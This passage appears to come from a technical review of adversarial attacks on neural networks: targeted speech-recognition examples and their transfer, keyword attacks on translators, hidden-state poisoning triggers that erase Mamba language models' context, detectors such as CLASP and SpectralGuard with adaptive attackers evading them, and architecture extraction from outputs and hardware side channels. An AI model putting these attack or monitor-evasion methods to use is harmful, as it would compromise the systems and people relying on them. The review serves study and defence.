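This falls to zero once the wanted character has the highest score. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its explanation.) The average distortion fell to −38 dB, but these examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output often resembled the target without matching it.

The attack needed the network's weights and about an hour of computing per example when examples were generated one at a time. A single gradient-sign step could garble a transcription but not produce a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the non-linearity of the sound processing and the many LSTM steps. Adding slight random noise to an example stopped the network from outputting the chosen sentence. Making the perturbation survive such noise required about 10 dB more distortion,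 and making it survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) later hid perturbations beneath louder sounds that mask them from human listeners, and still produced every target sentence. They also made examples that survived simulated room distortions.

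Knowing how a speech recogniser produces its text can also help an attacker choose which attack to try. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) looked for a single perturbation that would turn any recording into the same chosen text. Such perturbations existed for two designs that predict each piece of text partly from the text so far, but not for CTC models.

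### Keywords in translations and summaries

LSTM translators and summarisers are harder to attack in one respect, because their input is text as well as their output. An encoder turns the input into a hidden state, and a decoder generates the output one word at a time. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried either to change the word at every position of the output or to make chosen keywords appear somewhere in it. Both goals are easier than forcing a whole sentence, which they did not try to do.

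Let $z_t^{(w)}$ be the score of word $w$ at output position $t$, and $s_t$ the word originally there. For the first goal the attacker minimises

$$\sum_t \max\Big(-\epsilon,\ z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{w \ne s_t} z_t^{(w)}\Big),$$

which pushes some other word at least $\epsilon$ ahead of the original one at each position. For a set of keywords $K$, the loss is

$$\sum_{k \in K}\ \min_t\ \max\Big(-\epsilon,\ \max_{w \ne k} z_t^{(w)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big).$$

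The minimum lets each keyword go wherever it fits best. If a keyword trails the leading word by 5, 1 and 3 points at three positions, the attacker works on the second position. Two keywords could fit best at the same position, so Cheng and colleagues ignore any position that a keyword already occupies.

The attacker also has to keep most of the input words unchanged. An ordinary squared penalty on the perturbation tends to alter every word slightly, and each slight alteration may then become a different word. Cheng and colleagues instead penalise

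$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding of word $i$ and the minimum runs over the embeddings of real words. The first term shortens every change by a fixed amount at each step and removes any that are shorter than that. With an amount of 0.3, changes of length 0.2 and 1 become 0 and 0.7, so only a few words change. The second term keeps the altered embeddings close to real words, and after each step the attacker moves them to the nearest ones. When Cheng and colleagues ignored real words until the end of the search, the keyword attack failed on all 100 sentences they tried.

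The table shows results for news summaries, with inputs of 30 to 36 words, and for English–German translations, with inputs averaging 11.5 words. The ranges cover three summary datasets.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word at every position | 84–86% | 2.2–2.9 | 89% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | over 99% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
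| Two keywords | 88–97% | 5.0–5.6 | 91% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37–43% | 8.9–9.4 | 70% | 5.3 |

The first goal is weaker than it looks, because an output can count as completely changed when its words only move by one position. In one successful example, both the old and the new summary contain "the world". Many of the altered inputs also stop making sense. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, the attack changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended". Cheng and colleagues report that only 2.2% of the altered sentences they tested changed sentiment, but a sentence can lose its meaning without changing sentiment.

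The success rate with one keyword was 17% lower against a transformer than against the LSTMs. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that transformers are more robust. However, the transformer's input was split into parts of words, while the LSTMs' input was split into whole words, so the difference may not be due to recurrence.

### Recognisers trained alike

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would transfer to other recognisers. In later tests on DeepSpeech, such examples hardly transferred, even when the attacker's own model had the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed as the target. Such an attacker knows everything except the target's final weights, so this is the strongest evidence that knowing the architecture can be almost no help.

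Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the causes. They first changed one component of DeepSpeech at a time, but transfer stayed at 0% each time. They therefore built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 weights and a plain recurrent layer, and trained it to transcribe one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. Like DeepSpeech, it produced a character for each frame.

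They trained five copies in the same way, and each was about 95% accurate. They then attacked recordings that all five transcribed correctly, aiming for each of the other digits in turn, and tested each adversarial example on the other four copies. The attack penalised large perturbations but set no hard limit on their loudness. In each further experiment, they changed one part of the set-up and trained five new copies.

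| Change to the set-up | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed sound features | 60% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Images of digits, read as long rows of pixels, instead of sound | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

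Replacing the recurrent layer more than doubled the transfer rate, although the new layer had about as many weights. Abdullah and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that small differences between two copies compound from one time step to the next.

But recurrence cannot be the whole explanation. Abdullah and colleagues also trained several large recognisers without recurrent layers, on 1,000 hours of speech, and none of the examples transferred between them either. The length of the output may be enough to explain this. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, four would transfer together 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. At the convolutional recogniser's 88% per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer only about 15% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance of transferring an exact sentence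 falls as the sentence gets longer.

Image classifiers behaved very differently. Abdullah and colleagues trained small convolutional digit classifiers alike, and targeted examples transferred between them every time.

Transfer also depends on the choice of attack. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the DeepSpeech examples failed to transfer because they were fitted too closely to one model, and that robust perturbations matter more than similar models. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music and adds random noise while optimising them. CommanderSong's examples transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to iFlytek, a commercial one, so targeted transfer is possible between different systems. However, Olivier and colleagues point out that the perturbations in such songs are not small.

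Spoiling a transcription is much easier than choosing what it says. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), a single perturbation made using DeepSpeech spoiled the transcriptions of 88% of recordings on DeepSpeech and 63% on WaveNet, which is convolutional. The perturbation was about 30 dB quieter than the speech. As with images, the target's architecture matters less when the attacker doesn't need a specific output.

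### Why some newer recognisers share weaknesses

Many current recognisers are transformers, and adversarial examples do transfer between some of them, unlike between copies of DeepSpeech. Olivier and colleagues studied models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which combine convolutional layers with a transformer. These models are first trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, which is a form of self-supervised training. Developers then fine-tune them on transcribed speech with the CTC loss.

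The attack used Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together as surrogates and a third model to decide when to stop. It kept dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, to keep the perturbation from fitting them too closely. Olivier and colleagues made 85 examples, each with a full sentence as its target, and measured how many of the target's words other models output. The perturbations had a thousandth of the recordings' energy.

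| Target models | Share of the chosen words |
|---|---|
| Six, self-supervised on similar data | 50–81% |
| Two, self-supervised on partly or wholly different data | 20–22% |
| Four without self-supervised training | 6–8% |

One of the four resistant models was a transformer, which scored 6.5%, and another had recurrent layers and scored 5.9%. Switching from recurrence to transformers is therefore not enough to make targeted attacks transfer.

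To test the effect of training more directly, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without the self-supervised stage. Among versions that had it, attacks made on well-trained surrogates got 25% to 47% of the target sentence's characters right. Attacks between two sizes of the model trained without it got 19% to 23% right, barely above the 15% to 20% expected from two unrelated sentences. The models without self-supervision were also less accurate, but that does not explain the difference, because self-supervised models with equally poor accuracy were still vulnerable to attacks made on strong surrogates.

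Olivier and colleagues suggest that a recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the sound, so two copies may learn different features. They suggest that a model trained to predict the sound itself must learn more of its features, so two such models will have more in common. They did not measure this overlap, but they showed that an attack with a more precise goal needs the two models to share more. Among five small recognisers without self-supervised training, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of a transcription transferred 18% of the time, compared with 0% for full sentences in earlier work.

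For this kind of recogniser, an attacker gains more from knowing how developers pretrained the target than from knowing its layers. *Watch What You Pretrain For* does not completely separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, because all the vulnerable models also have very similar architectures.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Shared training does not always help an attack transfer between models. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) attacked networks that remove background noise from speech. Inaudible perturbations did not transfer between architectures, or even between three versions of the same model, Demucs. Perturbations made on two versions together only slightly worsened the output of the third.

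Three studies from 2026 cover recent speech recognisers, but they all test whether an attacker can spoil a transcription, not choose it. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a generator that perturbs live speech before receiving all of it. Perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 raised its word error rate from 2% to as much as 36%, and HuBERT's to 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper-small, a transformer that generates its output word by word and takes a different representation of the sound as input. An attacker who knew that the target was a CTC model like Wav2Vec2 would therefore have had a large advantage.

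That boundary depends on the attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial examples made on Whisper-small. Most attacks that added noise to the waveform transferred poorly to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Another attack altered the speech features computed by a self-supervised model and rebuilt the sound from them. It caused word error rates of 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec2, while people transcribing the altered speech had an error rate of 5.5%. The rate on Whisper-large was 53%, so the model from the same family as Whisper-small was still the easier target, but one comparison can't show whether this is due to the shared family or to differences in how fragile the models are.

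The largest effect came from shared weights. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, and tested them on private copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The examples raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% without any queries to the private model. Models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

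Training the private models to resist such examples reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8%. An attacker who knew the defence could fine-tune a surrogate from the same public model in the same way, but on different data. In tests on three Polish and Portuguese models, this raised the defended models' error rates to between 37% and 49%.

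## Can an input erase a recurrent network's memory?

A short piece of text can erase almost all earlier input from a recurrent network's hidden state. Experiments show this clearly for a single layer, but the damage to whole language models has been modest or hard to attribute to lost memory.

A recurrent network has this weakness because it keeps only a fixed-size hidden state as it reads. It can't go back to earlier tokens (words or parts of words), so it can't recover anything that has left the state. A transformer keeps an entry for every earlier token, and its attention layers can read any of them. A misleading passage may draw attention away from an earlier fact, but the entry for that fact is still there.

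### A step size that depends on the input

Most recent work on this weakness concerns state-space models, recurrent networks that update their hidden state with a linear rule at each step. *Mamba* (2023) introduced one of the best known. Each number $h$ in Mamba's state follows

$$h_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \log(1+e^{z_t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $b_t$ its weight and $\lambda$ a positive decay rate learned in training. The step size $\Delta_t$ depends on $z_t$, which the model computes from the current token. The token therefore affects how much of the old state survives. If $\lambda = 1$, the surviving fraction is $1/(1+e^{z_t})$, which is 98% at $z_t=-4$, 50% at zero and 5% at $z_t=3$.

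Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, analyse an exact form of the rule in which the new input gains whatever share the old state loses:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}.$$

Here $c_t$ is a value set by the current token, so each step takes a weighted average of the old state and this new value. Mamba's released code uses a slightly different input term.

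Mamba's designers intended large steps to clear the state, for instance at the boundary between two unrelated documents. Small steps let the model skip filler words. An LSTM's forget gate works similarly. An attacker tries to make the model clear its state in the middle of a text whose beginning still matters.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, showed that retrieval can depend heavily on the step size. They gave models built on Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, a name to look up, followed by a long phone book. Enlarging the step size on the digits of the right number made retrieval nearly perfect, and reducing it brought retrieval close to zero. They made these changes by editing the models' internal values, but text can also change the step sizes. Adding a single word to mark the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Copying only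 the step sizes from the marked phone book to the unmarked one produced nearly the same gain.

### Why six tokens could be enough

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, call a short sequence that overwrites the state a trigger. Suppose the trigger has $L$ tokens. Let $A_k$ be the matrix by which token $k$ multiplies the old state, and $v_k$ the input term it adds. Applying the update rule $L$ times to a starting state $h_0$ gives

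$$h_L = A_L \cdots A_1\, h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{L} A_L \cdots A_{j+1}\, v_j.$$

If no token in the trigger multiplies the length of a state by more than $\rho < 1$, then

$$\|A_L \cdots A_1\, h_0\| \le \rho^L \|h_0\|.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and six tokens, at most 1.6% of the old state is left. The last token's input term $v_L$ has not yet shrunk at all. If the attacker chooses that token to make the term as large as possible, with length $m$, the term outweighs the old state as soon as

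$$L > \frac{\log(\|h_0\|/m)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For a state 20 times as long as $m$, this takes five tokens when $\rho = 0.5$ and 29 when $\rho = 0.9$.

The argument is sound, but it also applies to ordinary text. Every step size is positive, so every token shrinks the old state, and enough tokens of any kind will erase it. A trigger is useful only if it does this much faster. Mamba's step sizes start training between 0.001 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, six tokens at those settings leave between 99% and 55% of the old value. The slowest-fading number in the state determines $\rho$, so the attacker needs tokens that produce much larger steps in nearly every part of the state at once.

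Le Mercier and colleagues searched for such tokens in the first layer of a Mamba model. They built six-token triggers one token at a time, choosing each token from 1,000 random candidates to make the layer's state after an abstract and the trigger resemble its state after the trigger alone. In the best of 100 runs, the cosine similarity between the two states reached 0.997, so the abstract had almost no effect on the state's direction. They call the search black-box, but an attacker has to read the hidden state to run it.

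Overwriting the first layer's state does not erase the whole memory, because each of the model's 64 layers has its own state and the deeper ones took in information about the abstract before the trigger arrived. This may explain why most triggers optimised for the first layer damaged the model's answers less than simple phrases did.

### What happened to whole language models

To test the answers, Le Mercier and colleagues built RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers published in 2025. In the main test, a model reads one abstract, a trigger and six other abstracts, then answers two true-or-false questions about the first. The skill score is

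$$\max(0,\ 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1),$$

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. The seven triggers were short phrases in ordinary language that nobody had optimised for the models. For the last two models in the table, the prompt also included a reminder of the first abstract's title, placed just before the questions.

| Model | Design | No trigger | Seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
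| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | State-space | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by an average of 62%, but the model was never good at the task. Its accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Across four versions of the prompt, five of the seven phrases significantly lowered accuracy, by 5.0 to 8.1 points, and the other two had no significant effect.

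It is harder to show that recurrence is the cause. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its performance was already so close to guessing that it could hardly fall. SmolLM3 started well above guessing and its performance barely fell, but it was trained to follow instructions and Mamba was not, which may explain the difference. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size. Yarden and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Mamba-2 model with 7.3 billion parameters, which would be a closer match for SmolLM3 despite its size.

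The phrases may also do something other than erase the state. One phrase, written to look like a finished answer, lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points when it included a statement that the earlier text had been deleted, and by 5.4 points when it included a statement that the text had been kept. Both versions lowered accuracy, which fits the erasure theory because erasure would not depend on the phrase's meaning, but Mamba may instead have responded as if the task were already finished. Adding a reminder of the abstract's title raised Mamba's average score under the triggers from 0.09 to 0.17. A title can't supply the answers, so if this gain isn't noise, some of the information had survived.

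The phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, and three raised its score. Le Mercier and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new triggers and revise them according to the benchmark scores. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced Mamba-2's score to zero, though the model had answered only about 56% of questions correctly without a trigger. A similar search on the original Mamba found no triggers much stronger than the first seven phrases.

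### Optimised triggers and the middle layers

Le Mercier and colleagues also measured the length of each layer's output just after the trigger. In layers 28 to 37, longer outputs went with lower scores, and for layer 29 they report a correlation of −0.97. The published values give that figure only if one of the seven phrases has a score of zero, which they explain elsewhere came from a program fault that cut the first letter off every answer. With the corrected score of 0.275, the correlation is about −0.1. Without that phrase, it is −0.94, but from only seven points. The phrase produced the longest output and did no harm, so a long output in layer 29 is not a reliable sign of lost memory.

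Layer 29 was still a useful target. In the version of the test with the title reminder, a trigger optimised to lengthen that layer's output reduced Mamba's score from 0.275 to 0.117. Six of the seven phrases did less damage in that version.

Only one optimised trigger made Jamba collapse. It contained a special end-of-text marker and also reduced the score of Pythia, a transformer, to zero, so Le Mercier and colleagues doubt that it worked through recurrence alone. The result may not be reliable, because they list Mamba's zero for the marker on its own as also a product of the fault in reading answers, and the skill score can't distinguish such a fault from guessing. Nemotron scored 0.958 with the marker.

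Le Mercier and colleagues adapted the seven phrases from known attacks on transformers, so an attacker could have tried them without the target's weights or any knowledge of its architecture. Knowing that the target was a pure state-space model would only have suggested that the phrases were more likely to work. The search with Gemini did not require weights either, but it required many scored answers from the target. Overwriting the first layer and optimising for layer 29 both required access to the model's internal values.

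### Why hybrids are harder to damage, or seem to be

Jamba and Nemotron combine state-space layers with attention layers, which can retrieve what the state has lost. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the roles of the two layer types in two other hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After each model had read a text, they deleted either the recurrent state or the entries stored for attention. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up exact items without the recurrent state, but could retrieve nothing without the attention entries.

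The result reversed when the text included an instruction to answer in a particular language. Models with only the recurrent state kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, while those with only the attention entries almost never used the right language, though they could still name it when asked. An attack that wiped a hybrid's recurrent state might therefore make the model ignore earlier instructions but still pass a test like RoBench-25.

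The recurrent layers can also direct the lookup. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), researchers copied the recurrent state of certain layers from one prompt to another, just before the final token. In 99% of cases, the model run on the second prompt then retrieved the entry requested in the first. This is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that lookups survive deletion of the state, because they deleted it before the model read the question, so the model could still work out what to look for. The same would be true of a trigger placed before the question.

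Nemotron's score dropped clearly only once, to 0.683. That drop does not look like erasure, because the phrase that caused it had no significant effect on Mamba and gave Mamba-2 its highest score. Le Mercier and colleagues also found that similar phrases made Jamba more susceptible to prompt injection (instructions hidden in its input), but they did not measure memory in that test.

### Noise and small changes

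An attacker can exploit a fading memory without erasing it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that in a single layer of Mamba and many related designs, a token's influence on later outputs fades at least exponentially with distance. The weights determine how fast it fades. To test how this affects robustness, they trained models to classify CIFAR-10 photographs read as a row of 1,024 pixels, then replaced some pixels with random noise. The table shows accuracy in percent; guessing gives 10%.

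| Model | No noise | Noise on last 32 pixels | Noise on first 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 12.6 | 65.8 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 65.4 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 |

An attacker who knew only that the target was Mamba and that it read the image from top to bottom would have known to put the noise at the bottom. The last inputs mattered most, as they did for the flow predictor that Roy and colleagues attacked. Mamba's input-dependent steps can't fully explain this weakness, since RWKV has fixed decay rates and did almost as badly. H3 is also a state-space model but lost much less, so the family alone doesn't determine how severe the weakness is.

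Small changes to every input are a different matter. Humphries and Midgley compare two runs of one number in the state, starting from the same value. Suppose that the change alters each step size by at most a factor of $e^r$ and each $c_t$ by at most $\eta$, and that $c_t$ stays between $-M$ and $M$ in the altered run. The two states then never differ by more than

$$\eta + 2M(e^r - 1),$$

however long the sequence is. With $M=1$, $\eta=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, the limit is 0.26. The errors don't pile up, because a step that takes in little new input also adds little error.

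This limit gives no protection against a trigger. Once an attacker can more than double or halve the step size, the limit exceeds $2M+\eta$, the farthest apart the two states could be anyway. Even for small changes, the guaranteed limits Humphries and Midgley computed for whole blocks of two trained models were more than 100,000 times larger than any change that gradient attacks produced.

State-space models for images have done fairly well against ordinary adversarial perturbations. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found that VMamba, one such model, was more robust than transformers. According to the survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024), this advantage is clearest in small models, and VMamba's weak points are the parts that write to the state and read from it. The step size gave some protection against white-box attacks. These results don't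 contradict the work on triggers, because changing pixels slightly is very different from inserting tokens chosen to produce large steps.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, show that attackers can mislead a state-space forecaster without gradients or any other access to it, because its output responds almost linearly to small changes in the input. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that use a recurrent model of their surroundings to control their movements. The danger there was too much memory, since altered observations early in a task still affected decisions after the attack had stopped. Frequent clean observations partly corrected the model's state.

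### Detecting triggers and protecting the state

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a detector that runs a document through Mamba before another model reads it. Decision trees then use the outputs of 26 Mamba layers to label each token as harmless or part of a trigger. They tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in an original version, a version with one or two triggers, and a version with harmless phrases in the same places.

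The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that were correct. Each document-level test used the alarm threshold that gave the best score.

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens, familiar triggers | 95.9% |
| Whole documents, familiar triggers | 99.3% |
| Whole documents, one trigger left out of training | 96.9% |
| Whole documents, unfamiliar types of trigger | 91.6% |

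The last figure averages three groups of triggers, and the worst group scored 82%. CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens, or roughly one résumé, per second.

False alarms could be a problem in practice, because triggers would probably be much rarer than in the test, where a third of the documents contained them. The document-level results imply that CLASP wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless résumés when it had been trained on the triggers, and about 9% in the worst group. At the lower rate, if one résumé in 1,000 contained a trigger, CLASP would raise about four false alarms for every correct one. Le Mercier and colleagues tested only résumés and 15 triggers, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. One of the 15 closely resembles the phrase that was harmless to Mamba, so CLASP may partly detect suspicious wording instead of lost memory.

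*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the state's survival more directly, by tracking the largest fraction of it that each layer keeps. The study's attack used the model's weights to find inputs that made that fraction as small as possible. The monitor had an F1 score of 96% against an attacker who ignored it and 84% against one who adapted to it. A version that tracked only one layer fell to 37% against an adaptive attacker. The results need replication, because Bonetto reports that the attack lowered a 130-million-parameter model's scores by at least 42 percentage points on tasks that included maths problems and programming. The model would have had to solve at least 42% of them beforehand, which is implausible at that size.

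A change to the architecture could prevent contraction in part of the state. Wang and colleagues modified each state so that one number never fades and another keeps nothing from earlier steps. In a four-layer Mamba, this raised accuracy at recalling paired items from 72% to 93%. The surviving fraction for the number that never fades is always 1, so no trigger can shrink what it holds. But new inputs still add to that number, so a trigger might add enough to obscure the old content. Wang and colleagues did not test the change against attacks.

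## How can an attacker find out the architecture?

Developers often say which public model they adapted, and an attacker can then look up its architecture. Otherwise, the attacker can infer much of the architecture from the model's outputs or from measurements of the hardware that runs it. With enough queries, an attacker can work out the architecture and weights of a small network almost exactly.

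### From the model's answers

Two networks may both classify an image as a 7 but rank different digits second. Oh and colleagues used such differences to infer how a network was built. They trained thousands of digit classifiers with known designs, sent 100 images to each, and trained another classifier to predict a network's design from its outputs. An attacker can send the same images to a hidden model and run its outputs through this classifier.

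The method predicted 12 attributes, eight describing the architecture and four the training. The table shows how often its predictions were correct on 1,000 unseen networks, depending on what the hidden model returned.

| What the attacker receives | Max-pooling | Filter size | Activation function | Average of 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 34.9% |
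| Most likely digit | 58.8% | 49.9% | 31.2% | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 73.6% | 64.0% | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| Ranking of the digits | 90.8% | 80.0% | 63.7% | 69.7% |
| Probabilities | 94.9% | 84.6% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| Probabilities for specially designed images | 99.5% | 97.7% | 88.4% | 80.1% |

The digit a classifier ranks as most likely reveals little about its architecture, because every classifier in the collection was at least 98% accurate and nearly all gave the same answer. They disagreed much more about the least likely digit.

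A model that returns only its top label can still reveal a lot if the attacker designs the image. Let $a_f$ be the attribute of a known network $f$, coded as a digit: 1 if the network uses max-pooling and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the image $x$ that minimises the average loss over many known networks,

$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_f\, \text{loss}\big(f(x),\, a_f\big).$$

An attacker can craft an image so that a hidden network's answer to it reveals part of the network's architecture. The image is made with a targeted attack on thousands of networks at once, in which the target label depends on each network's design. One such image revealed whether a hidden network used max-pooling 94.8% of the time, and another revealed the filter size 88.5% of the time. The method was much worse at counting fully connected layers, at 41.0% compared with 33.3% for guessing. Each image reveals only one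 attribute. The images also look unnatural, so a provider might notice them.

The attacker has to train the known networks first, and the hidden model may not resemble them. When the known networks had two or three layers of each type and the hidden ones had four, the method with designed images kept 81% of its advantage over guessing on the remaining attributes.

For ImageNet classifiers, Oh and colleagues predicted only the architecture family. They used the 19 pretrained networks from their transfer experiment and left one member of each family out of the training data. The method identified the left-out network's family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. It always chose one of the five families, so it would have misclassified any other network.

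Kalin, Ciolino and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box to White Box*, distinguished seven pretrained image classifiers by their output scores. Average precision, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84 on a set of only five images and 0.99 on nine other sets. But the method was tested on the same seven downloaded networks whose outputs it was trained on, so it may have recognised their particular weights instead of their architectures. It did much worse with two small language models. Given their replies to a few short prompts, it identified the right model about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

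### From the hardware

An attacker who has one device can study it and then attack every other device that runs the same model. Hu and colleagues considered an attacker who watches the traffic between a graphics processor (GPU) and its memory. The attacker sees which addresses the GPU reads and writes, and when, but not the data, so encrypting the data doesn't stop the attack.

Layers leave different traces because they use memory differently. A ReLU layer reads each number once and writes one number for each. It has no weights to reuse, so more than 98% of its reads go to main memory. A convolutional layer reuses its filters, so the processor can hold them in its cache, a small, fast memory that the attacker can't observe. A pooling layer writes less than it reads, and the layer at the end of a skip connection reads two earlier outputs and adds them.

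These traces are often ambiguous. A GPU splits each layer into smaller programs, sometimes more than ten for a single convolution, and some of these look much like batch normalisation or ReLU. When Hu and colleagues classified each program separately, about 30% of the results were wrong. They did better by also using the order of the layers, since designers tend to reuse sequences such as convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. An LSTM converted the series of measurements into a list of layers, using the CTC method that DeepSpeech uses to turn frames of sound into text.

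The error rate is the number of layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the list, divided by the true number of layers.

| Network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% |
| Inception | 11.7% |
| NASNet, designed by automated search | 13.2% |

In the ResNet-34 example, the errors involved only missing or extra batch normalisation and ReLU layers.

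The addresses then show how the layers connect. When a trained network runs, its weights and input image don't change, so the only data it writes and later reads are layer outputs. If one layer reads from an address that another has written to, the two must be connected. A skip connection appears as a read from an address that a much earlier layer wrote to.

The amount of data gives the layers' sizes. A ReLU layer reads nearly all of its input from main memory, so the volume of its reads gives the size of its input, which is also the size of the previous layer's output. The filter size is harder to determine. With an input $H$ pixels high, filters of size $K$, padding $P$ and stride $S$ (the number of pixels the filter moves at a time), a convolution's output has height

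$$\left\lfloor \frac{H + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

An input 56 pixels high gives an output of the same height with either 3-by-3 filters and padding of 1 or 5-by-5 filters and padding of 2, so the heights alone don't reveal the filter size. Hu and colleagues had to assume plausible filter sizes and strides, which is why their surrogates for ResNet-18 were not exact copies.

They also measured the memory traffic with Nvidia's profiling tool, on one model of GPU, rather than by tapping a physical memory connection. The experiment shows that memory traffic reveals most of the architecture, but not that an attacker could record the traffic accurately enough. Some inaccuracy would be tolerable, since random errors of 30% in the traffic volumes raised the error rate on randomly generated networks only from about 8% to 16%.

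In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) used a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable to recover a network's layers and their settings from a single query. Power use also varies with the type of layer, with convolutions producing repeating peaks and ReLU producing sharp spikes, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026).

In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured the electromagnetic signals from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks on small devices, without access to the chip's internal design. Earlier attacks had usually trained a classifier on known networks in advance, but a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. If each layer had 1,000 possible settings, ten layers would have $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to train on.

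Kurian and colleagues instead recovered the architecture one layer at a time. They ran candidate versions of the first layer on the same kind of chip, kept the one whose signal best matched the target's, and then moved to the next layer. In the example above, this would take at most 10,000 candidates. In tests that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, the method recovered layer types, filter sizes and numbers, strides, padding and activation functions with 99.91% accuracy. Knowing the activation function could help an attacker, since a mismatch greatly weakened transfer in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

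The attacker needs close physical access to the device but doesn't need the model's answers. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the device and know what software it uses. Kurian and colleagues even assume the attacker can set the target's weights to zero, which many attackers could not do.

### From exact reconstruction

An attacker can sometimes calculate a network's weights from its outputs. A network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs is linear in pieces, so its output changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, which produces a kink. Suppose $x$ is an input at which a first-layer unit with weights $w$ is about to switch. The attacker takes a small step $\delta$ in both directions and computes

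$$f(x+\delta) + f(x-\delta) - 2f(x) = g\,|w \cdot \delta|,$$

where $g$ is a number that depends on the later layers. Away from a kink, the result is zero.

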